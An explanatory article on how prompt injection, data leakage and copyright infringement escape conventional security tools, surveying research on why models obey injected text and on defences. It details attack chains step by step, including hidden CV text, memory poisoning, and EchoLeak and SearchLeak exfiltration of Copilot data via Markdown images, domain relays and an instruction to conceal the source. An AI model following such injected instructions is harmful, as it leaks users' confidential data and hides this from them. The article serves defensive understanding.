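# How prompt injection, data leakage and copyright infringement escape conventional security tools

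## The three threats and what conventional security tools inspect

Prompt injection, data leakage and copyright infringement are three risks an organisation takes on when it uses a language model, a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. Data leakage occurs when confidential information reaches people who should not have it, often through the organisation's own everyday use of the model. Copyright infringement occurs when the model's output copies protected work and the organisation uses the copy without permission. Most organisations already have firewalls, mail filters and other security products, but engineers developed the principles behind nearly all of them before language models were in use. How much these products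 help depends on what they inspect and on how an assistant built on a language model handles text.

### How a deployed assistant works

A model on its own only produces text. To make an assistant, a developer wraps it in ordinary software that gathers the model's input text and acts on its output. A single request runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer has written standing instructions: what the assistant is for, what tone it should take, which tools it may use and how to call them.
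2. A user types a request.
3. The surrounding software fetches emails, documents or web pages that may bear on the request. Engineers call this step retrieval.
4. The software joins the instructions, the request and the retrieved material in the context window, which is all the text the model receives at one time.
5. The model continues that text. Its output may be an answer for the user to read, or it may be a tool call, a short piece of text that names an action and its details, such as a file search and the words to search for. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again.

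The tool calls make the assistant an agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that its output can trigger actions. Users see little of what goes through the context window. An SC Media article produced with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the term "hidden context" for information that developers supply to the model and do not intend for users. This includes developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas, which describe what each tool does and accepts.

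A mid-sized firm, such as a kitchen equipment maker with three hundred staff, might use an assistant that reads email, searches company files and drafts marketing text. A sales manager asks it to summarise the weekend's mail and draft a reply to a customer who wants a quotation. The software retrieves forty emails, searches the price files when the model calls for it, and returns a draft. The same context window has then held text from the developer, the manager, some colleagues and a few dozen outside correspondents, and the software has searched the files with the manager's permissions.

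### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

One of those forty emails could contain an instruction to the assistant, and the assistant could follow it by looking up confidential contracts and sending their contents to the stranger who wrote the email. An employee could ask an innocent question about budgets and get figures from a salary file that someone had carelessly left open to the whole company. A draft brochure could repeat a paragraph from a cookery writer's book almost word for word, and the firm could print it.

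In the email attack, an outsider can target the firm without a password, just by writing to an address that the assistant reads. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone without direct access to a system plants instructions in material its model reads. The attacker often wants to exfiltrate confidential data, which means moving it to someone not entitled to it, but the injected instructions could also make the assistant delete files or distort a summary.

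In the salary case, there is no attacker. The firm exposes its data by using its own system, which harms the firm and the colleagues whose pay is in the file. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, describes two routes for this kind of disclosure. In the first, users paste sensitive material into prompts, and it is later exposed through sharing, logs or misuse of the context. In the second, the developer has connected the model to private data sources, and the model includes that data in its output. A successful injection may also lead to data loss, but the two threats differ in whether an outsider initiated the loss.

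The brochure harms the cookery writer, a third party who has no dealings with the firm. Copyright infringement is a legal risk rather than an attack. It involves no intruder or leaked secret, and the firm may first hear of it in a letter from the writer's lawyer. One technical cause is memorisation, in which a model retains training text or images closely enough to reproduce them. This copying can happen without anyone at the firm intending or noticing it.

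Security practitioners rank prompt injection and data leakage as the top two of these risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August, with prompt injection first, as in both earlier versions. Sensitive information disclosure, OWASP's term for the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel, is second, as it was in the 2025 edition; it ranked sixth in 2023, according to the security company Tripwire. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, has risen from sixth to third. Copyright infringement is not among the ten entries, which is reasonable for a list of security risks, but a firm that relied on the list alone would overlook it.

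The order rests mostly on opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the weighting and a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases counts for one-quarter. Of those incidents, 6,639 carried enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look much the same if attackers had seldom tried. A vulnerability database is also a poor place to look for attacks on a particular firm's assistant. Sensitive information disclosure has firmer support for its second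 place, because the vote and the incident record agree closely.

### What the conventional tools inspect

A firewall controls the traffic that passes between networks, such as between the kitchen firm's offices and the internet. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how much of that traffic different kinds of firewall examine. The most basic kind, a packet filter, ignores the contents of each data packet and checks only its source and destination addresses, protocol, direction, and perhaps port number, which generally identifies a service such as web or mail. Stateful inspection adds a table of open connections, so that the firewall can drop a packet marked as part of an exchange that never began. Application firewalls also compare the contents with the vendor's profiles of harmless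 activity. They can stop an email attachment that is an executable program, block the command that writes a file to an outside server, or flag a username a thousand characters long.

Firewall rules can also cover outgoing traffic, or egress. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend that organisations block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit, an approach known as allowlisting. They acknowledge that a firewall can inspect only traffic it can read. Encryption hides the contents, although some gateways can decrypt a message, examine it and encrypt it again before sending it on. In 2009, before today's language models, they had already observed that firewalls had become less effective because threats had moved towards the application layer, the part of network traffic that carries the content of mail and web pages.

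A web application firewall sits in front of a web server and applies rules to its requests and responses. According to OWASP's *Web Application Firewall*, these rules usually target SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the site expects something like a name, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page so that other visitors' browsers run it. Rules can detect traces of both attacks because code has a fixed syntax and looks out of place in a name or search term. Tailoring the rules to one application can take significant effort, and staff have to keep adjusting them as the application changes.

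Incoming mail goes through other checks. UCO's *Email*, a help page for users of Microsoft's mail service, lists filters for the sender's network address and the envelope (a message's delivery details), anti-spam filters, and signature-based malware protection, which looks for features of known malicious programs. Microsoft also sells a link filter, Safe Links, which scans and rewrites the web addresses in an incoming message and checks them again when the recipient clicks. The second check uses a Microsoft list of known malicious links, and administrators can add a live scan of suspicious ones. Mail filters also check wording to some extent, since spam has typical phrases, but they look for the wording of advertising and fraud aimed at human readers.

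Access control limits who can reach which resources. In the remote-access systems that Scarfone and Hoffman describe, an administrator sets these permissions for users and groups, and users prove their identity with a password, a digital signature or a hardware token. The system checks the requester and the resource, but not the reason for the request. This matters for assistants because, as Invicti points out, an agent can call tools, modify files and send emails with the privileges of the user who deployed it.

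A website sends a content security policy with each page, listing the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images and other items. The browser refuses to load them from anywhere else. Site owners adopted these policies mainly to defend against cross-site scripting. They also matter for assistants, because many assistants display their answers as web pages, and an answer can include the address of an image that the browser will try to fetch.

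Of the conventional tools, data-loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect content most closely. They check files and traffic for confidential data, using patterns, fingerprints or labels, and block or log what they find. According to Texas A&M's *Data Loss Prevention*, the university's DLP tool, Microsoft Purview, checks email and attachments, shared documents and chat messages, as well as copying to USB drives, printing and uploading on Windows computers. Microsoft's guidance for Australian government bodies explains how Purview recognises confidential data.

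The simplest method is to search for a pattern. If every case number consists of three letters, a year, a hyphen and three digits, a single line of code will find such numbers and little else. An eight-digit employee number is harder to identify, because so many other numbers have eight digits. Administrators therefore set the tool to treat a match as more reliable when a phrase like "employee number" appears within, say, ten characters of it. Exact data matching avoids some of this guesswork by searching for values from the organisation's own records, such as actual customer numbers, so the tool can ignore numbers that merely resemble them. A document fingerprint captures the layout of a standard form but not what people write in it, so any completed copy will match. Purview also has trainable classifiers, machine-learning models that learn to recognise a type of document, such as résumés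 or non-disclosure agreements, from examples and counterexamples.

Sensitivity labels rely on an earlier decision about the document. A label is a mark on a file or email, such as "confidential", for other software to enforce. Staff or a tool can apply it. In one Microsoft example, a policy looks for credit card numbers in stored files, then labels and encrypts any file that contains them. If text is separated from its label, a visible marking may still help. When an employee pastes part of a marked email into a chat with an outsider, DLP can detect the marking and prevent the disclosure, but only if the employee copied the marking too.

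At the kitchen firm, a DLP rule would easily catch a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers. A sentence revealing that the firm will drop its cheapest range of ovens in March is just as confidential, but it has no special format, doesn't resemble a form, and has no label once someone retypes it in a new message.

### The claim to be tested

These tools mostly check an address, an identity, a code signature or a known pattern of data. The claim to be tested is that the three threats depend instead on what permitted text means or whose work it copies. A plain email from a respectable address gives the mail filter nothing to match, whether it asks for a quotation or directs the assistant to the contracts folder. The budget question comes from an employee who is allowed to open the salary file, so access controls would not block it. Exact matching and fingerprinting compare the brochure with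 the firm's own records and forms, but catching the cookery writer's paragraph would require comparing it with other people's books.

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) claim that nobody designed traditional security measures with prompt injection in mind, which is hard to dispute. They also make the stronger claim that web application firewalls and related defences fail against attacks that combine injection with older web exploits. All three work for Preamble, which holds a patent on defences against injection, so they have a commercial interest in these claims. They concede that few studies have looked at how often such combined attacks succeed in practice. SC Media makes a similar argument about data leakage, citing cases such as that of Samsung employees who exposed semiconductor source files by asking ChatGPT to debug their code. None of its cases involved malware,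 phishing or a breached firewall.

The strong claim doesn't follow from the mild one without further evidence, because a tool can stop a harm without detecting its cause. A firewall that blocks unknown destinations will stop the assistant from sending the contracts to one, whatever led it to try. Vendors have also extended the older products. In a Microsoft demonstration, an employee types confidential text into the website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, and Purview blocks the text as it is sent because it matches a DLP policy. The block depends on that match, so it would stop a customer's card number but let through the news about the ovens unless someone had added the name of the range as a keyword.

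## Why a language model follows instructions hidden in its input

When an email contains a request for the contents of the contracts folder, an ordinary mail program only displays the text, but an AI assistant may open the folder. This is because of how a language model turns the text in its context window into output.

### From text to behaviour

Before the model runs, the software splits everything in the context window, whoever wrote it, into a single sequence of tokens. The model has a table that gives each token in its vocabulary one list of numbers, called an embedding, so "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared developers' instructions with 50,000 messages from users. They found that 62 to 82 per cent of the distinct tokens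 in the instructions also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at every position with a weighted sum of values from that position and the ones before it. Pant and colleagues split the sum by origin:

update = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted tokens

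The model combines its instructions and a stranger's text in the same weighted sum. Training can make the weights on the stranger's text small, but the arithmetic doesn't keep them at zero, and an assistant that gave no weight to an email could not summarise it. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer or tool call is complete.

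Training explains why a model can obey a stranger's words and not just be influenced by them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that an early model might have continued a simple sum with another sum instead of the answer. Users got answers by setting out the text like a script, with a line for the user and a line for the assistant. Developers later turned these lines into formal role markers, which the software places around each piece of text to identify it as the developer's, the user's, the assistant's or a tool's. They also trained models on many examples of requests being carried out. After such training, the most likely continuation of a request is an attempt to carry it out.

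### A CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's software that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to those instructions. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview.

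Suppose the candidate wrote the sentence in white letters on a white page. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV. Software that extracts the words usually discards their colour, so the hidden sentence enters the context window as ordinary text. The model now has two instructions to continue from, the recruiter's and the candidate's, and the second makes approval a more probable continuation. Whether approval becomes the most probable one depends on the wording and on the model's training. A human reader who found the sentence would treat it as information about the candidate, and would probably count it against them.

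### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar attack that security engineers already knew. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report of the flaw to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits that report to Jon Cefalu and the first public demonstration, in September, to Riley Goodside. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, and GPT-3 followed an order in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

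SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a website visitor has typed:

```
query = "SELECT price FROM ovens WHERE name = '" + typed_text + "'"
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types another quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will treat the rest of the typed text as part of the command. That text might ask for the customer table. A parameterised query prevents this:

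```
query = "SELECT price FROM ovens WHERE name = ?"
database.execute(query, [typed_text])
```

The question mark reserves a place for a value. The typed text can fill that place but cannot change the structure of the command, so the database just searches for an oven with that text as its name. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. Programmers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries, but using them prevents the attack completely.

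Willison wanted the same for GPT-3, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader replied that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, but that injections in the input field still worked. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the existing design of language models.

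Instructions and data are hard to separate in a prompt partly because they share one token sequence. Another obstacle is that a user may well want an assistant to do what an email asks, such as send a customer the requested quotation, whereas a database never needs to act on a value such as the name of an oven. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain data when the user asks for a summary, but can imply a directive to share project details when the user asks for something else. A placeholder in a prompt, like the question mark in an SQL query, would have to mean "use this text, and carry out those requests in it that the user would want carried out", and no rule of grammar can determine which requests those are.

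### Is the model "inherently confusable"?

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a fix will come. He argues that engineers can enforce the difference between instructions and data in a database because it processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and markings all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He would therefore treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises organisations to limit what the model can do, and to consider not using one if they cannot tolerate the remaining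 risk.

The post states in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. Its premise about tokens supports only the weaker claim. Models also use next-token prediction to do things very reliably, such as answering a French question in French. Nothing in their design labels the language of a question, but they learn to compute it, and in principle they could learn to compute the source of a sentence too. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), they partly do. Providers train models to give more weight to developers' and users' instructions than to tool output, and ordinary training conversations reinforce the habit. Forging role markers also helps attackers, which it wouldn't do if the markers had no effect.

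Pant and colleagues have tried to prove that a learned boundary between trusted and untrusted text must fall short. They consider the best possible guess at which kind of text a piece of a model's internal state came from. If both kinds are equally common, the guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of internal states and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap therefore causes some error, although at a TV of 0.98 the error would be only 1 per cent. They also argue that training covers a finite number of phrasings while attackers have endlessly many, so good behaviour on the phrasings used in training does not guarantee good behaviour on others.

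That is a good reason to distrust any promise that such a model can itself prevent every attack. But one step of the proof wrongly treats "cannot guarantee" as equivalent to "fails", and the point about finite training applies equally to answering in French. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a comparable limit for a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, the filter cannot make every output safe. Neither result gives the share of real attacks that would get through.

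Whether a learned boundary is reliable enough depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure could do. Measurements of the failure rate must account for attackers. A model that answers one French question in a thousand in English does little harm, because nobody is searching for that question. But an attacker can search for the one phrasing in a thousand that works, and then use it repeatedly. A recruiter who reads every approved CV could tolerate an error rate that would be ruinous in an assistant that can email contracts.

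### How a model registers the source of a passage

Ye and colleagues looked for the learned boundary inside the models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers at one token and estimates the token's role. In real conversations, text inside the user's markers also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on those conversations could have learned to recognize the style instead of the markers. The researchers therefore placed identical passages of ordinary web text, 1,250 sequences for each model, inside five kinds of marker, so that only the effect of the markers could distinguish the five versions. The markers were those for system text (the developer's instructions), user text, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output.

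They then applied the probes to text whose style and markers disagreed. In a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored on average 85 per cent for the reasoning role with correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent with markers that assigned the whole conversation to the user. Across four models and 200 real conversations, text in a user's style but inside tool markers scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text, and never more than 20 per cent as tool output. A stranger's email to the kitchen firm's assistant would likewise score highly as user text if it were phrased like a request from the sales manager.

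To relate these scores to attacks, the researchers wrote 212 templates around one command to upload a secret file. Some stated that the user had written the command. The researchers hid the templates in web pages, asked an agent to summarise the pages, and recorded 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts where the command scored lowest as user text, and in 70 per cent where it scored highest.

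In another experiment, six models refused harmful requests at least 96 per cent of the time. When researchers added forged reasoning to the requests, about 60 per cent succeeded, even when the justification was absurd. The researchers then had another model reword the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic phrasing, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

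The rewording is the best evidence that style itself makes the attacks succeed, because the argument stayed the same. The agent experiment is weaker evidence of cause. Declaring that the user wrote a command might also increase compliance in other ways, although the scores still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the declared role. Ye and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that models resist familiar attacks by memorising them and that the boundary between roles does not exist in the models' internal representations. In one of their tests, standard injections succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, and memorisation may not explain all of that resistance. They also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger models might separate the roles better.

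### The routes into the context window

In direct injection, the person using the system supplies the text. Goodside's translation request was one example. Another came in September 2022, when Twitter users sent messages that made a recruitment company's bot reveal its instructions.

In indirect injection, a third party supplies the text, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can put it on a web page that the system may retrieve, send it by email, or hide it in something the victim will copy and paste. The text can also be inside an image, and a short injection can make the model fetch a longer one.

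An instruction's wording alone may not reveal an attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which can be harmless when the user types it and malicious when it arrives in a document. The paper also describes accidental injections, in which a model acts on instructions meant for human readers.

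Automatically fetched link previews can allow indirect injection without the user opening anything. Many mail and chat programs fetch a linked page as soon as the link appears, to show its title and a short description. If the software also passes this material to an assistant, a stranger's text enters the context window. Browser assistants can require almost as little action from the user. Greshake and colleagues found that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could take instructions from the page the user had open, even when the instructions were invisible.

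An injection can also outlast the conversation, because some agents keep a memory between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes how the software updates this memory at the end of a session from a record that includes whatever the tools returned, then retrieves entries relevant to the new task before the next session. An instruction from a web page on Monday may therefore return on Thursday as one of the assistant's own notes. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the weak point is that systems retrieve these entries without verifying their origin. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about the user, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8 per cent of cases. A stored memory does harm only if the software later retrieves it and it changes the output.

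Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describe prompt injection as an attack on the application around the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say that a jailbreak defies the model designer's intentions, while an injection defies the user's. This definition fits indirect injection well but direct injection poorly, because in direct injection the user is the attacker. Hines and colleagues use the terms differently and count jailbreaking as injection by the user. The distinction still matters to a firm. A model that refuses every dangerous request might forward the contracts anyway, because forwarding files is a normal part of an assistant's work.

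### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed spotlighting, which changes untrusted text to make its origin obvious and uses the developer's instructions to explain the change to the model. The simplest version, delimiting, puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple instruction to output one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the instruction took over the output in between 50 and 60 per cent of cases. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to about 3 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still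 mostly performed well.

These markings are just more text in the same sequence. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so people who imitated the tones could make free calls. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them too. Random symbols that change with every request are much harder to forge, but an attacker can still look for wording that the model follows despite them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which suggests that it may do little to help the model identify the text's origin.

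Nasr and colleagues tested a fixed set of attacks against spotlighting and recorded success rates as low as 1 per cent. When they searched for attacks adapted to the defence, the rate rose above 95 per cent. One attack that beat a related defence presented the malicious step as a requirement for completing the user's own task.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in tool output. For compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranking one were absent. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, a simplification that would also make the model ignore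 the customer's request for a quotation. The trained model resisted attacks better on all their main tests. On two tests, however, it refused harmless requests that resembled attacks more often than before, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

OpenAI has since extended the method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini against another model that kept inventing new conflicting instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on the company's fixed set of injection attacks rose from 44 to 100 per cent. The researchers then paid 127 people to try to make the model break higher-ranking rules, refining their attempts as they went. These testers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model and 11.7 per cent with the trained one, or 7.1 per cent when a second copy of the model checked the answers. Training made each attempt less likely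 to work, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. Only 0.4 per cent of individual attempts on the trained model succeeded, but the testers made an average of 52 attempts per task. An automated attacker trained against the same model also improved steadily.

The nearest thing to a parameterised prompt is a change to the embeddings. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes software that labels each token as instruction or data according to its source, then applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens. The word "send" therefore has a different embedding in an email than in an instruction, and an outsider cannot change the label by typing a marker. Averaged over several small models with no special safety training, attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. Pant and colleagues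 cite this design as an early example of the separation they call for on the basis of their proof. However, the model still has to learn from examples how to treat the labels, and its later layers still combine untrusted text with the rest of the input.

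## How an injected instruction takes data out of a deployed assistant

When an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email and opens a folder of contracts, the stranger gets no data until it leaves the firm. The data can leave only through the software around the model, which may send email, open web pages or display images.

### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The kitchen firm's assistant meets all three if it searches the contracts folder, reads mail from anyone, and can send replies.

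Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft. An assistant with no access to confidential files might follow the instructions in the stranger's email, but it would have no confidential data to send. If it read only text written by trusted staff, the stranger could not give it instructions. If its output could not reach an outside machine, the injection might still make it copy the contracts, but the copy would stay on the sales manager's screen. Closing this outward route does not prevent the other harms an injection can do.

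The outward route is the hardest of the three to find and close. Sending email is an obvious one, but Willison also counts loading an image and showing the user a link to click. Any request for a web address sends the whole address to the server, and an address can carry extra text at the end. If an attacker owns the server and the assistant puts a price list into the address of an image, the attacker can read the prices in the server's log, even if the image doesn't exist.

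Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A firm that connects tools from several makers cannot count on such a fix, because the dangerous combination may exist only in its own setup. A single tool can also create that combination. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offered a connector that let an assistant read private code, read public problem reports that anyone can file, and propose changes that outsiders could see.

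### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email someone who does. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot leak data from its context window. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

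The email first had to be retrieved into Copilot's context window. Many retrieval systems turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on routine matters such as staff induction and leave, and repeated their instructions in each section. They did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but it fetched their email for questions on various topics. The email was plain text with no malware, so an ordinary mail filter had little to detect.

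Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to catch injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning an assistant or AI. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples would probably help, but office workers also ask each other to look up confidential information in ordinary messages.

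The instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context. Access control did not prevent this because Copilot had the employee's permissions, and the employee was allowed to see the data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. This is another example of the confused deputy, since the email's author used the employee's access through Copilot.

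The attack then had to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page converts into headings, links and pictures. The model could put the secret into the address of a link, but Microsoft's output filter removed links to outside sites. In Markdown, however, the address can go right beside the link text or separately, with a short label connecting the two, and the filter did not cover the second form. The researchers now had an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

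To avoid needing a click, the researchers had the model produce an image, which browsers fetch automatically, and used the same notation to pass the filter. The chat page's content security policy, a conventional safeguard, stopped them for a while. It allowed images only from a list of domains, most of them Microsoft's, so the browser blocked the request to the researchers' server.

They searched the list for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, had one, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without that step. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested the attacker's address with the secret inside it. The policy permitted every request the browser made. Microsoft's error was to list a domain as safe when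 a service on that domain would forward requests to any address. A firewall at the employee's office would have detected only a connection to Microsoft, which a firm that uses Microsoft 365 can hardly block.

The last safeguard was that Copilot usually names its sources, which might have drawn attention to a strange email. The email contained an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

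Ravia calls this a zero-click attack, and the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack did require the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context window, but that is little protection for someone who uses Copilot every day.

#### Disclosure and evidence of use

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install when Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

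Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) includes a 14 June assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft was well placed to know, because the zero-click version would have sent every stolen item through a Teams server. However, outsiders cannot check Microsoft's logs.

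Ravia also describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison (2025), in a note on the day of publication, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are partly compatible. Hiding data in a web address was an old method, but Ravia argues that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious page or could extract only limited data.

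Reddy and Gujral assessed which defences would have stopped the attack. They rate a stricter content security policy as sufficient to prevent the automatic leak, along with a proxy that fetches only images carrying a valid signature. They rate a rule that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default as insufficient, yet elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement seems right, because such a rule removes the untrusted content. They based all these ratings on reasoning about public accounts and did not run any experiments.

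### SearchLeak: an injection through a link

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to take data out of Copilot, through the search page in its enterprise version. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses, which Microsoft registered as CVE-2026-42824. One was a prompt injection, and the other two were of types web developers have known for years.

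The injection came in a link. Copilot's search page, like many others, accepts a query in its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot searched for this text but also followed it as an instruction. An attacker could therefore write a request to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address, then send it to the victim as a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that judge links by their destination would be unlikely to block it.

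This route also bypasses any training to rank the user's instructions above those in retrieved text. The software submitted the attacker's words as the user's own query, so a model trained this way would presumably have followed them.

The second weakness was a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answers in a marker that made the browser show any web code as plain text instead of running it. But it added the marker only when the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as the model produced it. The browser therefore requested the image as soon as the image code appeared, before the safeguard took effect.

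The content security policy would still have blocked a request sent directly from the browser to the attacker's server. But it allowed images from Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches the picture at any address it receives in order to analyse it. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request the outsider has chosen.

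Taler argues that every step in the attack was necessary. Without the injection, the attacker could not have put image code into the answer. A safeguard that acted in time would have neutralised the code, and without the Bing relay the browser would have refused the request. The demonstration stole the title of an email, and email titles often contain one-time security codes. Copilot could also reach the victim's calendar and any files the victim had permission to open.

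The attack ends almost the same way as EchoLeak, but uses Bing instead of Teams. Microsoft had closed the earlier route but left at least one other permitted domain that would forward a request. Taler advises security teams to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak.

#### How severe was it?

Published severity ratings for SearchLeak range from medium to the maximum. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry of 4 June, labels the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's standard scale. It also records that nobody had exploited the flaw and that Microsoft had already fully mitigated it.

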